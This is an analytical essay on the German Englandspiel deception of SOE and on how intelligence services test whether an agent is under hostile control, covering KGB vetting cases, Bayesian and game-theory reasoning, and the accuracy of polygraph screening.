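*Englandspiel* ("England game") is the usual name for the German operation that took over SOE's radio links with the occupied Netherlands. Hermann Giskes of the Abwehr ran it with Joseph Schreieder of the Sicherheitsdienst, the SS intelligence service.

The first two Dutch SOE agents in the case, the radio operator Huub Lauwers and the saboteur Thijs Taconis, parachuted in on the night of 6 November 1941. An informer named Ridderhof soon told Giskes that they had come to build an armed organisation. According to englandspiel.eu, which relies on Lou de Jong's official Dutch history of the war, Giskes did not believe him and told him to go to the North Pole. The operation's other name, North Pole, came from this remark. Ridderhof used feed material from Giskes to win the confidence of a resistance contact.

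The Germans were also recording Lauwers's transmissions. In 1941 they had captured an MI6 agent along with many coded messages, and SOE had adopted MI6's code system. By February 1942 a German codebreaker, E. G. May, understood how the system worked.

The Germans arrested Lauwers on 6 March 1942. He agreed to transmit for them and left out his security checks, expecting London to realise he had been caught. London treated the messages as genuine and told him to prepare for another agent. The agent, Nol Baatsen, landed on 27 March, and the Germans arrested him at once. Lauwers later tried a cruder warning, putting the letters CAU at the start of a message and GHT at the end, but London did not react to that either.

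Each agent who landed could bring another radio and set of codes. The Independent reports that the Germans controlled 18 radio channels to London by April 1943. They used them to report invented resistance groups and successful acts of sabotage. If London asked for an agent to come home, the Germans reported some misfortune that kept him in the Netherlands.

During the first months some agents stayed free for several weeks. From the end of May 1942 the Germans usually met them at the landing ground. For example, according to the publisher Boom's account, the Sicherheitsdienst arrested two agents on the night of 29 November just after they had gathered up their parachutes, because the Germans had received the telegram announcing their arrival. One of the two, John Ubbink, helped expose the operation a year later.

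### Why London ignored the checks

London noticed at least one missing security check, but SOE responded by radioing the operator that he ought to use his checks, which told the Germans that there were checks to extract. According to heroespath, a self-published account, the Germans then obtained the second check and included both from that day on. In other accounts, captured operators kept transmitting without the checks, so it is unclear how long London could still have noticed that they were missing.

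The same account gives the best-known excuse for the Dutch section. Messages often arrived garbled, so staff were used to mistakes, and Charles Blizard, then the section's head, dismissed the missing check. The account is weak evidence for what Blizard said, but the reasoning is plausible for a first message, because an officer who stops replying over a slip may abandon an operator who has not been captured and badly needs help.

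It is a poor explanation for what followed. Hugh van der Mandele, an economist writing in the journal *Intelligence and National Security*, suggests that psychologists would diagnose "tunnel vision", a reluctance to consider alternatives to a preferred belief. There was also an institutional reason to keep that belief, because SOE was competing with MI6. Van der Mandele counts only two other advantages that SOE held until March 1943, in France and Norway. If the Dutch section had admitted that the Germans controlled its networks, it would have lost nearly everything it had to show for its work.

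Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, drew the opposite conclusion from the same traffic. Operators in occupied territory encoded their messages in a hurry, often frightened and in bad light, so mistakes were normal. Marks noticed that messages from the Netherlands, unlike those from every other country, contained none. He inferred that someone with time, training and a safe place to work was encoding them.

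This also undermines the excuse that operators left out their security checks through carelessness. One operator might forget his checks, and another might encode perfectly, but it would be strange for a whole country's operators to do both.

Marks looked for further evidence. He later described a British operator who ended a transmission with HH, the customary German sign-off, short for "Heil Hitler". The man at the other end replied HH at once, as a German operator would from habit. Marks also sent a deliberately garbled message that he thought a German cryptographer could decipher but an ordinary agent could not. The reply showed that someone had read it.

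Marks's superior told him to discuss the matter with nobody. In January 1943 Marks reported that all or nearly all of SOE's agents in the Netherlands were in German hands, but months passed before anyone acted. This account comes largely from Marks's own 1998 memoir, which presents him as having been right. His argument about coding mistakes is still good, because it doesn't depend on any sign that the Germans could have forced a prisoner to reveal.

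The Royal Air Force had its own reasons for doubt. Its aircraft reached the Dutch dropping zones unopposed, but the Germans fired on them as they flew home and shot down 12 in less than a year. The flights stopped after May 1943.

### How the game ended

In the autumn of 1943 Ubbink and another captured agent, Pieter Dourlein, escaped from Haaren prison. They reached Switzerland and told the Dutch legation what had happened, and the legation passed this on to the British. Giskes had prepared for this by telling London, over a captured radio, that the two men had gone over to the Germans.

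The British imprisoned the two agents when they reached London and held them until after the Normandy landings in June 1944. Both men were loyal and could have exposed SOE's false agents, but the false agents had already discredited them. The Dutch government later honoured both men.

By then Giskes had little left to gain. On 1 April 1944 he stopped pretending to be an agent and sent SOE a mocking message. He complained that SOE was trying to do business in the Netherlands without his help, and promised future visitors the same reception as before.

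By the usual count, the Germans captured 54 agents sent from England, of whom four survived. Most of the others were killed at the Mauthausen concentration camp in September 1944. Counts vary with who is included. A question in the British Parliament, recorded in Hansard's *Captured British Agents Mauthausen*, referred to 47.

The damage continued after the deception ended. British commanders no longer trusted the Dutch resistance, and in September 1944 they ordered the airborne division at Arnhem not to work with it. The division badly needed the local information and communications that the resistance could have supplied.

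### Incompetence or deliberate sacrifice

Many people in the Netherlands doubted that stupidity alone had caused all this. One theory is that a traitor in London gave the agents away. Another is that the British knew about the captured radios and sacrificed the agents to make Germany expect an invasion of the Netherlands.

The Dutch parliament's inquiry into the wartime government, which fills 19 published volumes according to the Nationaal Archief, covered the secret services. Its evidence from London was limited. Its representatives visited British officials there, but no British official witnesses attended the hearings in The Hague, as Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden acknowledged in Hansard's *British Secret Service Mr H M G Lauwers*. The inquiry's report instead included a Foreign Office statement of December 1949. In it, the Foreign Office admitted mistakes but did not find "the slightest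 grounds" for believing in treachery, according to Hansard's *British Secret Service Allegations*.

A government's statement clearing its own officials is weak evidence, and the loss of SOE papers makes this one harder to check. An MP asked why the government had destroyed wireless messages that the Dutch inquiry wanted, and the minister replied that SOE had left a large volume of records to deal with when it closed (Hansard, 1953). That is an ordinary reason for destroying papers, but a government with something to hide could give the same one.

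M. R. D. Foot, SOE's official historian, rejected the theory of betrayal and blamed "sound police work on the German side, assisted by Anglo-Dutch incompetence in London". He also found that other SOE sections had missed signs of captured radios, and German operators successfully deceived SOE in the same way in France. Poor checking and a strong wish to believe in one's own networks would explain all these failures, but a plan to sacrifice the Dutch agents would not explain those in other sections. Under such a plan, the British would also have had to sacrifice bombers, crews and large quantities of weapons.

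The theory of sacrifice can also be made to fit almost any blunder. Under it, London was protecting the deception both when it ignored a missing check and when it reminded an operator to use his checks. To distinguish sacrifice from incompetence, we would need a document showing that somebody in London knew the radios were in German hands and chose to keep sending people. Without one, incompetence is a much better explanation for the drops of 1942 and early 1943.

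It is harder to rule out that someone in London recognised the truth during 1943 and let the radio traffic continue for British purposes. The flights had stopped by then, and a service may knowingly keep talking to an agent whom the enemy controls. But that would mean exploiting a disaster after it had happened, which is different from planning it.

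## The tests an agent can be put through

Leo Marks invented a test for one case when he sent the Netherlands a garbled message that only a trained cryptographer could read. Services also have standard tests, and *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025) lists six: corroborating an agent's reports through other sources, giving him specific tasks and operational tests, collecting information about him, polygraphing him, penetrating the opposing service, and putting him under surveillance. Orleans thinks a service should consider all six and keep revising its judgment. The CIA tried to make such reviews systematic with its Agent Validation System, formally introduced in 1991.

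Many of the public worked examples come from the KGB. The Interpreter's *Notes on Exposure of the Enemy's Set-Ups* (2018) is a summary translation of a top-secret KGB training text from 1971, which had a print run of 50. "Set-ups" are what this report calls dangles. Weiss, in *Summaries of Newly Obtained KGB Training Manuals*, writes that Russia still keeps such texts classified because its intelligence academies teach from them. Outsiders can't check the examples, which involve the KGB and its allies. The KGB picked them to teach vetting, so most end with an officer catching somebody. They are good evidence of what the KGB told its officers to do, but weaker evidence of how well those methods worked.

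### Corroborating his reports

The officer compares what the agent delivers with what the service knows from other sources. False reports count against the agent, and so do reports that a careful newspaper reader could have written.

In London, a Hungarian officer was paying a man called Veb, who worked for a trade firm and claimed to have military connections. Headquarters complained that his information contained nothing beyond what was in the press. When Veb promised a very important document, the officer asked for a photocopy, compared it with a copy his service had obtained separately, and found that Veb's was a forgery. The officer then pressed him for his source. Veb gave a name and a telephone number, but the person didn't exist and the number was someone else's. The KGB thought he might have been a British plant but was more likely an adventurer who wanted money, which would make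 him a fabricator.

Corroboration works best against people like Veb, who have no real secrets to hand over. It does little against feed material, the true documents that a controlling service hands over through an agent, and these may contain another country's secrets. A code clerk whom the KGB called Mavr sold the Cubans the Spanish foreign ministry's code, which seemed to be excellent evidence in his favour. The Cubans later concluded that he worked for American intelligence, which had given away a Spanish secret to make him believable. So an officer who asks whether the opposing service would have released a document also has to ask whose secret it was.

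The opposing service may control the second source as well as the first. It can also make a report come true, as the KGB did in 1987 when it sent the dangles that its false volunteer Zhomov had predicted.

### Tasks and operational tests

In an operational test, the officer gives the agent a task whose right answer he already knows, or one he can watch the agent carry out. He might ask the shipyard engineer for a drawing that his service already has. If the engineer's copy has altered measurements, somebody has probably tampered with it.

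The KGB advised checking what a contact left out when asked about the close friends of some neutral person. If he omitted those who worked in research centres or secret offices, it might be because his controllers didn't want anyone to approach them. Another KGB test was to set a task that a private person couldn't manage without help from a powerful service, so that success counted against the agent.

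The Cubans tested Mavr with a small suitcase. They told him to take it to a place two hours from the capital and give it to a traveller, or bring it back if nobody came. He brought it back. The suitcase showed signs that he had started to open it and then stopped to avoid leaving traces, but he might only have been curious. A microphone hidden inside provided stronger evidence, revealing that he was working for the Americans.

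A controlling service can often help its agent pass a test. East German intelligence asked a West German journalist, "Jack", to describe four West Germans at a trade firm in France. It believed one of them was a senior West German intelligence officer, and it included the other three to hide its interest in him. Jack returned with accurate details about all four and later volunteered that the suspected officer was a spy. This made the East Germans trust Jack more, though a later test convinced them that he was a West German dangle.

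The agent can also avoid the test. An American journalist the KGB called John told a Polish officer he could carry out tasks on a trip to the Middle East, but when he received one, he said the trip was off. Honest people's trips fall through too, so an excuse like this justifies another check but doesn't prove disloyalty. Tests can also reveal what the officer doubts, because the opposing service sees the questions.

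### Collecting information about him

An officer can also investigate the agent's past by checking registers and directories and talking to former neighbours and colleagues. A false biography counts heavily against the agent, although some people lie about their past for private reasons.

The KGB's most elaborate example is "Guber", a German lieutenant who surrendered on the Soviet front in 1943. He helped expose two fascist groups in his prison camp, and by 1950 Soviet intelligence was training him for undercover work in West Germany. He said he had been a medical student at Jena and that his father was a Munich dentist named Wilhelm. Investigators found that the dentist had existed, but a neighbour said he had no children. The supposed family home had been bombed, and the British had removed the university's archive. Eventually the investigators found an old accountant who had issued the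 students' ration cards and still had the lists, which did not include Guber.

He confessed that the British had captured him in Africa, trained him and sent him to surrender to the Soviets. The ration lists are good evidence that he lied about his studies, but the evidence for the British connection is his confession to Soviet investigators after his arrest, when he had every reason to tell them what they wanted to hear.

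The case also shows how a service can protect a false biography. It can borrow a real family, choose an address that no longer exists and rely on records that the other side can't reach. War also destroyed many honest people's records, so missing papers prove little on their own.

Information about an agent is also only as reliable as the person who supplies it. Bulgarian intelligence assessed a foreign ministry typist called Liviya through a doctor who was already its agent and whose wife had been at school with her. He reported on her views, love affair and money troubles, and she eventually became a valuable source. In another case, an agent the KGB had not heard from for a long time recommended someone's cousin in a foreign ministry. The KGB investigated and found that the agent was working for local counterintelligence.

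### Surveillance

Surveillance can catch an agent meeting people he hasn't told his case officer about. "Charles", a Belgian foreign ministry official, complained that he was short of money but wore good suits, and his information was either wrong or impossible to check. KGB watchers followed him after his meetings with their officer and saw nothing. They then followed him to and from work and found him in a park with a counterintelligence officer an hour before work began.

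The first attempt failed because a controlling service expects watchers around a meeting and can keep its distance. It can also replace personal contact with side communications that watchers cannot see. In its own capital, it has a good chance of noticing foreigners who follow one of its citizens.

Watchers may see something suspicious that has an innocent explanation. A Czech officer in Latin America sent two colleagues in his place to a meeting with "Armando", an insurance employee. They found local counterintelligence watching the spot. When Armando later brought "secret materials" to the embassy, the Czechs decided that he was a dangle. But counterintelligence might have been watching because it suspected the Czech officer, or suspected Armando of wanting to help him.

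### A source inside the opposing service

A source inside the opposing service is the strongest test. The other tests examine the agent's reports, answers, biography and movements, all of which that service can prepare. A source inside it can see its own records of the case. If he finds the engineer's name on a list of people approved to pass feed material, it doesn't matter how convincingly the engineer behaves.

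According to Orleans, the first agents Ames betrayed to the KGB in 1985 were several whom the CIA had already identified as KGB dangles and was running to find out what the KGB wanted. The KGB learned from him which of its dangles had failed, and this helped it design better ones.

An inside source is better at exposing an agent than at clearing him, because the source may not know about every case. For example, an honest source in a satellite service could have searched its files and missed that the KGB secretly controlled one of the service's agents.

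A source used to check an agent also has to be validated, since he is either another agent or a defector. If the opposing service controls him, it can use him to clear its false agents and discredit genuine ones, as happened when the CIA discarded Fedorenko's reporting.

The FBI never fully resolved a problem of this kind. Aleksei Kulak, a KGB officer in New York, was visiting an FBI office when somebody asked whether the KGB might be watching the building. He replied that his colleagues were all out covering a meeting with "your guy, Dick". Smithsonian Magazine's *When the FBI Spent Decades Hunting for a Soviet Spy* describes the mole hunt that followed and calls the matter unsettled. The Week's *The inside man* puts the number of logical suspects at about 500. The FBI had a mole if Kulak was honest and well informed, but if the KGB had sent him, his remark had turned the FBI against its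 own staff.

Two inside sources can also contradict each other. The CIA's *Of Moles and Molehunters* discusses Edward J. Epstein's 1978 book *Legend*, which suggested that the KGB had sent the defector Yuriy Nosenko partly to negate what another defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had revealed. An officer who accepts this reasoning can treat anyone who contradicts his preferred source as further proof of the deception, which leaves him no way to discover that the source is wrong.

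A service can look for claims that it can check without trusting the source. In August 1985 the KGB defector Vitaly Yurchenko told the CIA about cables that described a former CIA employee, "Robert", as a KGB source. According to a US Congress report on the Ames case, the CIA worked out that Robert was Edward Lee Howard, who fled the country two days after the FBI confronted him. Howard's flight strongly supported what Yurchenko had said about him, but it was weaker evidence of Yurchenko's loyalty. Howard had already left the CIA, so the KGB would have lost less by exposing him than by exposing a serving officer. Yurchenko also returned to the Soviet side that November.

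### Marked information

A service that suspects a leak can give each suspect a different version of a secret and see which version reaches the adversary. British officers called this a barium meal, after the drink that shows up on an X-ray.

Suppose three people know about a planned meeting with the engineer. The service tells one that it will take place at the station, another at the museum, and the third at the harbour. If the home service's watchers appear at the museum, suspicion falls on the person who was told about the museum. Written documents can be varied in more ways. Three paragraphs with two versions each make eight distinguishable copies. But differences in wording disappear if the adversary only receives a summary, so it is safer to vary a fact that the adversary will want to act on.

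The test works only if the service can see what the adversary does. Begoum describes a related technique in which a service plants information through a double agent to provoke a reaction, then observes the reaction through a separate operation. He thought this required very skilfully designed material and a planner who knew a great deal about the other service.

After Jack had passed the test with the four officials, the East Germans used a simple form of marked information on him. He sometimes travelled to a Scandinavian country on business, and they asked him to find out about three Germans there. They reasoned that if Jack was a dangle, West German intelligence would learn of the East German interest in these people. Jack again returned with accurate details. Some time later, East German intelligence officers in Bonn reported hearing about the interest in the three. The Interpreter records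 that this convinced the East Germans that Jack worked for West German intelligence.

It was better evidence than his accurate answers, because he had no control over what the officers in Bonn heard, but it was not conclusive. One of the three might have noticed Jack's questions and reported him, or someone in East German intelligence might have leaked the names. Giving a different set of names to another contact would have helped to distinguish between these possibilities.

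A test that draws no response is even harder to interpret. In late 1985, after the arrests of several agents, the CIA suspected that the KGB was reading its communications and ran what the US Congress report calls "probes and tests". The KGB made no response that the CIA could detect. The main leak turned out to be Ames, so the lack of response may have correctly indicated that the communications were secure, but it did not reveal the real cause. An adversary may also not respond because it recognises the bait, or because it would rather protect its source than act on what he sends.

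### What remains possible in a denied area

Most of these tests require access to the agent or freedom to operate near him. In Moscow, CIA officers couldn't safely follow a Soviet official or question his neighbours. A polygraph test requires an examiner, a machine and far more time than the few minutes a meeting could last.

Paul Redmond, whom Orleans quotes, wrote that Western services without a source inside the opposing service had to judge an agent by the value of the intelligence the agent supplied, any corroboration from other sources, and the circumstances of the case, especially how it started.

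The CIA had all three for Tolkachev, though the start of his case was ambiguous. He volunteered, as a dangle would, but he kept trying for a year without encouragement.

Even corroboration is of limited help, because the recruiting service can most easily corroborate facts it already knows, and an opposing service loses least by giving those away.

Orleans therefore wants officers in denied areas to know the habits of the particular service they face. This knowledge helps only until the service changes its habits. In 1971 Burton Gerber found that the KGB had not used a staff officer as a dangle in any of the cases he studied. His colleagues gradually came to treat this as a rule, but the KGB later used Zhomov, a staff officer, as a dangle.

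### Warning signs on both sides

The KGB also listed signs in a contact's behaviour that should make an officer suspicious, and several match those Orleans identifies from the American side.

| Warning sign | KGB guidance, 1971 | Orleans | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports get worse | His information quickly loses its value | After a good start, he delivers little that would hurt the other side | He has lost access |
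| Access doesn't fit the job | He mentions an interesting workplace but can't get at its secrets | He claims only occasional access to things his post should show him | His office restricts who sees what |
| His story doesn't hold together | He contradicts himself about his life | His motive is weak, and an acquaintance contradicts it | He is hiding something private |
| He is evasive | He changes the subject and leaves tasks undone | He answers test questions vaguely | He is frightened |
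| The offer is very convenient | He has interesting information at the first meeting | He appears just when the service needs what he knows | He has planned his approach carefully |

Orleans adds that the KGB's foreign intelligence officers were suspicious of volunteers who immediately offered to spy and arrived with a complete plan for staying in touch.

The two lists differ on contact. The KGB warned about people who were pushy, asked personal questions, kept requesting new assignments and tried to put the officer in their debt or draw him into something compromising. Orleans is more worried about an agent who keeps his distance and dictates when and how contact takes place. The settings probably explain much of the difference. In Western capitals a dangle could meet a Soviet officer over dinner and try to entrap him, while in Moscow the KGB benefited from keeping the CIA away from its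 dangle.

Genuine agents show many of these signs. Tolkachev was pushy and kept asking for more meetings, so anyone applying the KGB's list to him could have made a respectable case that he was a dangle. Orleans accepts that a sign that justifies concern in one case may also appear in a genuine agent.

The KGB told its officers that no single method was reliable and that they should combine several. That is sensible, but the results are not fully independent, because one controlling service can prepare the agent's documents, answers and life story together. Passing three such tests therefore gives less assurance than passing three independent ones. Evidence which the service didn't know it had to prepare, such as the ration lists from Jena, gives more.

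The KGB also believed that its opponents sometimes sent crude dangles, expecting them to be caught, to make officers reluctant to deal with real volunteers. One of its own examples suggests how that could work. In 1968 the Czech embassy in Paris received three issues of a classified aviation journal from an unknown sender. A man the KGB called Albert then came to ask whether they had arrived. The officer who met him was evasive, and Albert left without giving an address and never came back. The KGB conceded that the Czechs may have been too cautious.

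## How much a test result should change the estimate

An officer who combines several tests, as both the KGB and Orleans advised, still has to decide how much each result should change his opinion of the agent. He can calculate this with Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory. To use it, he has to estimate how likely it was before the test that the agent was under hostile control, how often a controlled agent would pass the test, and how often a genuine one would.

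### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Suppose a draughtsman at the engineer's shipyard volunteers to spy. Judging by earlier volunteers from that country, the recruiting service puts the chance that the home service controls him at 20 percent. Expressed as odds, this is 1 to 4: one chance that he is a controlled agent for every four that he is genuine. Bayes' rule in odds form is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

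The likelihood ratio is the chance that a controlled agent would produce the evidence, divided by the chance that a genuine agent would.

The draughtsman then delivers a true report that damages his country. The recruiting service thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a genuine agent would do this but only a 10 percent chance that a controlled agent would, because the home service would usually refuse to release such material. The likelihood ratio is 10/60, or 1/6. Multiplying odds of 1 to 4 by 1/6 gives odds of 1 to 24, so the estimated probability that he is controlled falls from 20 percent to 4 percent.

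Counting volunteers gives the same answer. Out of 100 such volunteers, 80 are genuine, and 48 of those deliver a damaging report. Of the 20 controlled volunteers, 2 deliver one. So 2 of the 50 volunteers who deliver a damaging report are controlled, or 4 percent.

If the home service were willing to give up such material half the time, 10 of the 20 controlled volunteers would deliver. They would make up 10 of the 58 who delivered, or about 17 percent. The report would be just as true and damaging, but it would barely change the estimate.

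| Chance that a controlled agent delivers | Likelihood ratio | Estimate if he delivers | Estimate if he does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/6 | 4% | 36% |
| 30% | 1/2 | 11% | 30% |
| 50% | 5/6 | 17% | 24% |
| 60% | 1 | 20% | 20% |

If delivering a report lowers the estimate, failing to deliver one must raise it. In the first row, half of all volunteers deliver, and the estimate for them falls to 4 percent. For the other half it rises to 36 percent, so the average is still the original 20 percent. An officer who treats a good report as careful deception and a poor one as careless deception breaks this rule, because he lets no result lower his estimate.

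A good result counts against an agent only if a controlled agent is more likely than a genuine one to produce it. The KGB used this kind of test when it set a task that no private person could manage alone.

The rule also explains how two careful officers can disagree about the same report. An officer who shared Angleton's suspicions might start at 80 percent instead of 20. The damaging report would bring him down to 40 percent, which is still far too high for him to trust the draughtsman. Two more independent reports of the same quality would bring him below 2 percent. Evidence can persuade someone with strong suspicions, as long as he doesn't change the likelihoods to protect his first opinion.

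The numbers are hard to estimate. A service can estimate the starting figure from its files, but those files leave out controlled agents it never detected and may list genuine volunteers as hostile. The chance that the home service would release a particular secret is a guess about another organisation's habits, and the table shows how much the final estimate depends on that guess.

An estimate of zero is especially dangerous because later evidence can't change it, since zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Gerber found that the KGB had not used staff officers as dangles, and his colleagues came close to an estimate of zero when they treated that finding as a rule. If 5 percent of dangles were staff officers, a review of 30 dangles would still have about a one in five chance of finding no staff officers.

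### What passing the test must cost

The home service chooses how often its controlled agents pass, so the likelihood ratio depends on what that service stands to gain or lose. Economists who study signalling look for tests that only one kind of person finds worth passing. A test of a doubtful agent meets this condition if the home service would lose more by letting a controlled agent pass than it would gain from the agent's credibility, and a genuine agent would still find passing worthwhile.

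Suppose the draughtsman's credibility is worth $50 million to the home service. The service would release a drawing whose loss would cost the navy $5 million, so his delivering it is little evidence that he is genuine. It would not release one whose loss would cost $200 million, so if he delivers that, he is probably genuine.

But the draughtsman's credibility may be worth billions if the home service is planning a surprise attack and needs the other side to believe one false report. The service would then release even the $200 million drawing, so a test that works in ordinary years can fail just when a false report would do the most harm.

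How much a test result should change the estimate depends on how much giving the secret away harms the service that releases it, which may be very different from the secret's value to the service that receives it. Giving away Mavr's Spanish code, for example, may have done the Americans little harm. The home service also loses little if it knows that a mole has already handed over the same drawing. But the fear of punishment that Orleans describes among KGB officers makes them more reluctant to release a secret than the national interest alone would.

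Keeping up a deception can also force a country to act against its own interests. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a contest between a "Target" and a "Spy" who may secretly be watching it. The Target wants its actions to suit its circumstances, but it also wants to mislead the Spy. In the shipyard case, if the home service had passed a false figure for the submarine's diving depth, the navy would have to keep the submarine above that depth wherever foreign sonar could track it. An observer who saw the submarine obey that limit for years would have some reason to believe the figure, because obeying a false limit would keep the navy from using the submarine's full diving range.

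A test favours controlled agents if genuine agents are more likely to fail it. If the CIA had required every Moscow volunteer to give his name and employer in his first note, Tolkachev would have failed, because he feared that the note would reach the wrong hands. A dangle, a false volunteer sent by the KGB, could have signed without risk.

### What game theory adds

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations where each person's best choice depends on what others choose. Several economists have used it to study trust in informants, and their models treat the likelihoods as the result of someone's strategy.

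Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a person who must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The other person becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information, and in some situations he then benefits if he decides to "cash in" his reputation. On this model, a hostile informant supplies what Begoum called build-up material because he expects to benefit later from behaving well early on.

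*Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) models how such a reputation might develop. One of its examples is a health agency that issues warnings about an infectious disease; the model is not about espionage. In each period the sender learns whether a state is high or low and sends the receiver a message about it. The sender always wants the receiver to act as if the state were high. The receiver does not know whether the sender is strategic or follows a fixed and fairly honest rule. At the end of each period, the receiver learns whether the message was true.

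At lower levels of reputation, the strategic sender chooses at random between telling the truth, which builds his reputation, and lying, which exploits and damages it. He generally tells the truth less often as his reputation improves. At very high levels, he always lies when it suits him, and the receiver still believes him.

Suppose the recruiting service has lowered its estimate of the chance that the draughtsman is controlled to 4 percent. Suppose also that genuine agents report accurately and that a controlled agent would lie in his next report. The next report is then 96 percent likely to be true, and for most purposes the service should believe it. The home service can exploit that trust, and its opportunity to do so may last longer in practice than in the model, because the recruiting service may not learn for years whether a report was true.

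In *Trusting a Double Agent*, Grant (2021) models a double agent who pursues his own profit. The agent deals with two hostile services and can gain an advantage only at the expense of one that trusts him. The more a service trusts him, the more inclined he is to side against it, and he is more tempted to cheat whichever service trusts him more. In one equilibrium, a service trusts him only some of the time, and he switches sides unpredictably. Both services can rationally trust him fully only if some agents are loyal to one side rather than to profit.

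This conflicts with Burkett's view that trust and liking make an agent more reliable. Both may be right, but about different people. Grant's result fits the willing double agents whom Begoum compared to confidence tricksters, while Burkett was mainly writing about people with one secret employer. An officer who doesn't know which kind of agent he has should be careful about letting the agent see that he no longer doubts him.

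*Le Bureau des Légendes* (Galiani and Mettola La Giglia, 2026) models agents who serve two services under coercion. Such an agent lasts only while the beliefs of both services stay within a "corridor of survival", where each still finds it worth continuing. In the model, the arrangement inevitably collapses. One service learns about the agent from how hard he works and from the traces his activity leaves, so the work that makes him useful also exposes him, and the risk of discovery builds up over time. The game also has a known end, after which the players have no future to protect, so their reasons to cooperate unravel backwards from it. The expected length of a case depends on how well the services monitor, how severely they punish and what protection costs, and it falls exponentially as the number of rival services grows.

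According to the paper, its predictions are consistent with history, from the British officer Kim Philby to the mole hunts of the Cold War. This is weak support, because Philby spied for Moscow out of conviction, so he is a poor example of coercion, and because the public record consists mostly of cases that collapsed.

The analysis can also include pay. Ho, of National Chengchi University in Taiwan, used contract theory from economics to study when a country will hire a spy, why he defects and how the enemy can use him as a double agent. The paper starts with a game in which one of two countries knows whether a new weapon exists, and offers four ways to design a spy's contract to deter defection.

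Suspicion can distort a genuine agent's reports as well. In *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001), an adviser wants exactly what the decision maker wants, but the decision maker suspects her of bias towards one option. This gives her a reason to lie to avoid looking biased, and if she cares enough about her reputation, she conveys no information at all. For example, the shipyard engineer might discover that the new submarine performs badly. A home service would want its enemies to believe this, so reporting it would make him look like a controlled agent. If he knows that his case officer doubts him, he may leave it out. Heavy suspicion can therefore deprive the service of a true report, and his silence may later look like evidence against him.

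### Several tests with the same weakness

When test results are independent, the officer can multiply their likelihood ratios. Suppose each of three tests always passes genuine agents and passes controlled ones 30 percent of the time. Of 1,000 volunteers with the original 20 percent risk, 800 are genuine and all of them pass. About 5 of the 200 controlled ones pass all three tests, because 30 percent of 30 percent of 30 percent is under 3 percent. The estimated risk that a volunteer who passes all three is controlled therefore falls below 1 percent.

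But the home service may have prepared its agent's biography, answers and documents together. If 30 percent of controlled agents have been prepared this way and pass every test, while the rest fail every test, the same 60 controlled agents pass each of the three tests. The estimate is 7 percent after the first test and still 7 percent after the third. An officer who multiplied the ratios would underestimate the risk by a factor of ten.

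Most real cases would fall between these two. If only 1 in 10 controlled agents is ready for every test of this kind, more testing will eventually catch the others. The 20 who are ready will remain alongside the 800 genuine agents however many similar tests the service adds, so the estimate cannot fall below about 2.4 percent. To lower it further, the officer needs a test that could catch even a well-prepared agent, as the Jena ration lists caught Guber.

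The weakness may also lie in the recruiting service. If a mole reads the test plans, the home service can prepare for all the tests, however different they seem. If the same officer interprets every result and wants the case to succeed, his hopes can bias every interpretation.

### The polygraph

The polygraph seems to offer different evidence, because the home service can't alter a man's heart rate the way it can alter his documents. The machine records heart rate and several other bodily processes while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner uses the charts to infer whether the person is lying.

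A polygraph records physical responses such as heart rate and sweating, and cannot detect a lie directly. Fear of being thought a liar can change these responses, even in a truthful person. For this reason, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review of polygraph screening for the US government, saw little basis for expecting extremely high accuracy. It cited evidence that truthful people may react as a liar would if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already believe they are guilty. A genuine volunteer who knows that his case officer suspects him is in much the same position.

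The reviewers measured accuracy using 57 studies of tests about specific incidents, typically mock crimes. They concluded that such tests could tell lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", if the people tested had not been trained to beat them. Most of the relevant research was of low quality.

The National Research Council measured polygraph accuracy with an index that is 0.5 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect test. The index can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen liar's chart looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person's. The council plotted 52 sets of laboratory results alongside curves for index values of 0.81 and 0.91.

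Polygraphs are almost certainly less accurate in real use than in studies. Laboratory tests vary less than real ones, and in many field studies the examiner already knew the evidence or the test influenced the outcome of the case. Polygraph examiners argue that laboratory studies underestimate the test's accuracy because people with a lot to lose react more strongly, but the National Research Council found neither a convincing theory nor clear evidence for this.

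Screening employees is harder than investigating an incident because the questions are less specific. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer, but "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" may trouble an honest employee who once said too much at dinner. Spies are also very rare among employees. To show why that matters, the review used a hypothetical example with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which was better than the reviewers expected in practice.

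| | Set to catch most spies | Set to avoid false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Spies among those who fail | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 20 |

With the first setting, investigators would have to find 8 spies among 1,606 people. With the second, they would have only 41 people to investigate, but 8 of the 10 spies would have passed, as the real spy Ames did. The second setting classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but declaring everybody loyal without a test would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

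The reviewers concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. If agencies used it anyway, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they can follow up with a more accurate test, which agencies using the polygraph did not have.

The reviewers accepted that polygraph programmes might deter some spies and prompt others to confess. These benefits depend on people believing in the test, whether or not it works. The same belief can lead a service to relax its other precautions.

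A polygraph is more useful for testing a volunteer the service already has reason to doubt than for screening its employees, because controlled agents are much more common among such volunteers than spies are among staff. At the first setting in the table, spies fail 80 percent of the time and loyal people 16 percent, for a likelihood ratio of 5. If the service starts with a 20 percent estimate that the draughtsman is controlled, failing raises the estimate to about 56 percent and passing lowers it to under 6 percent.

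Those figures hold only if nobody has taught the draughtsman how to beat the test. People can deliberately alter every bodily process the polygraph measures, and the reviewers found that some countermeasures apparently worked under laboratory conditions. They were most concerned about people who pose major security threats, because those people have the motive and the resources to learn countermeasures. A controlled agent has an intelligence service to train him. If training cut the failure rate of controlled agents from 80 percent to 40, passing would lower the estimated chance that the draughtsman is controlled only from 20 percent to about 15. The reviewers did not see any classified research on countermeasures, so services may know more than the published evidence shows.

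### Machine lie detection

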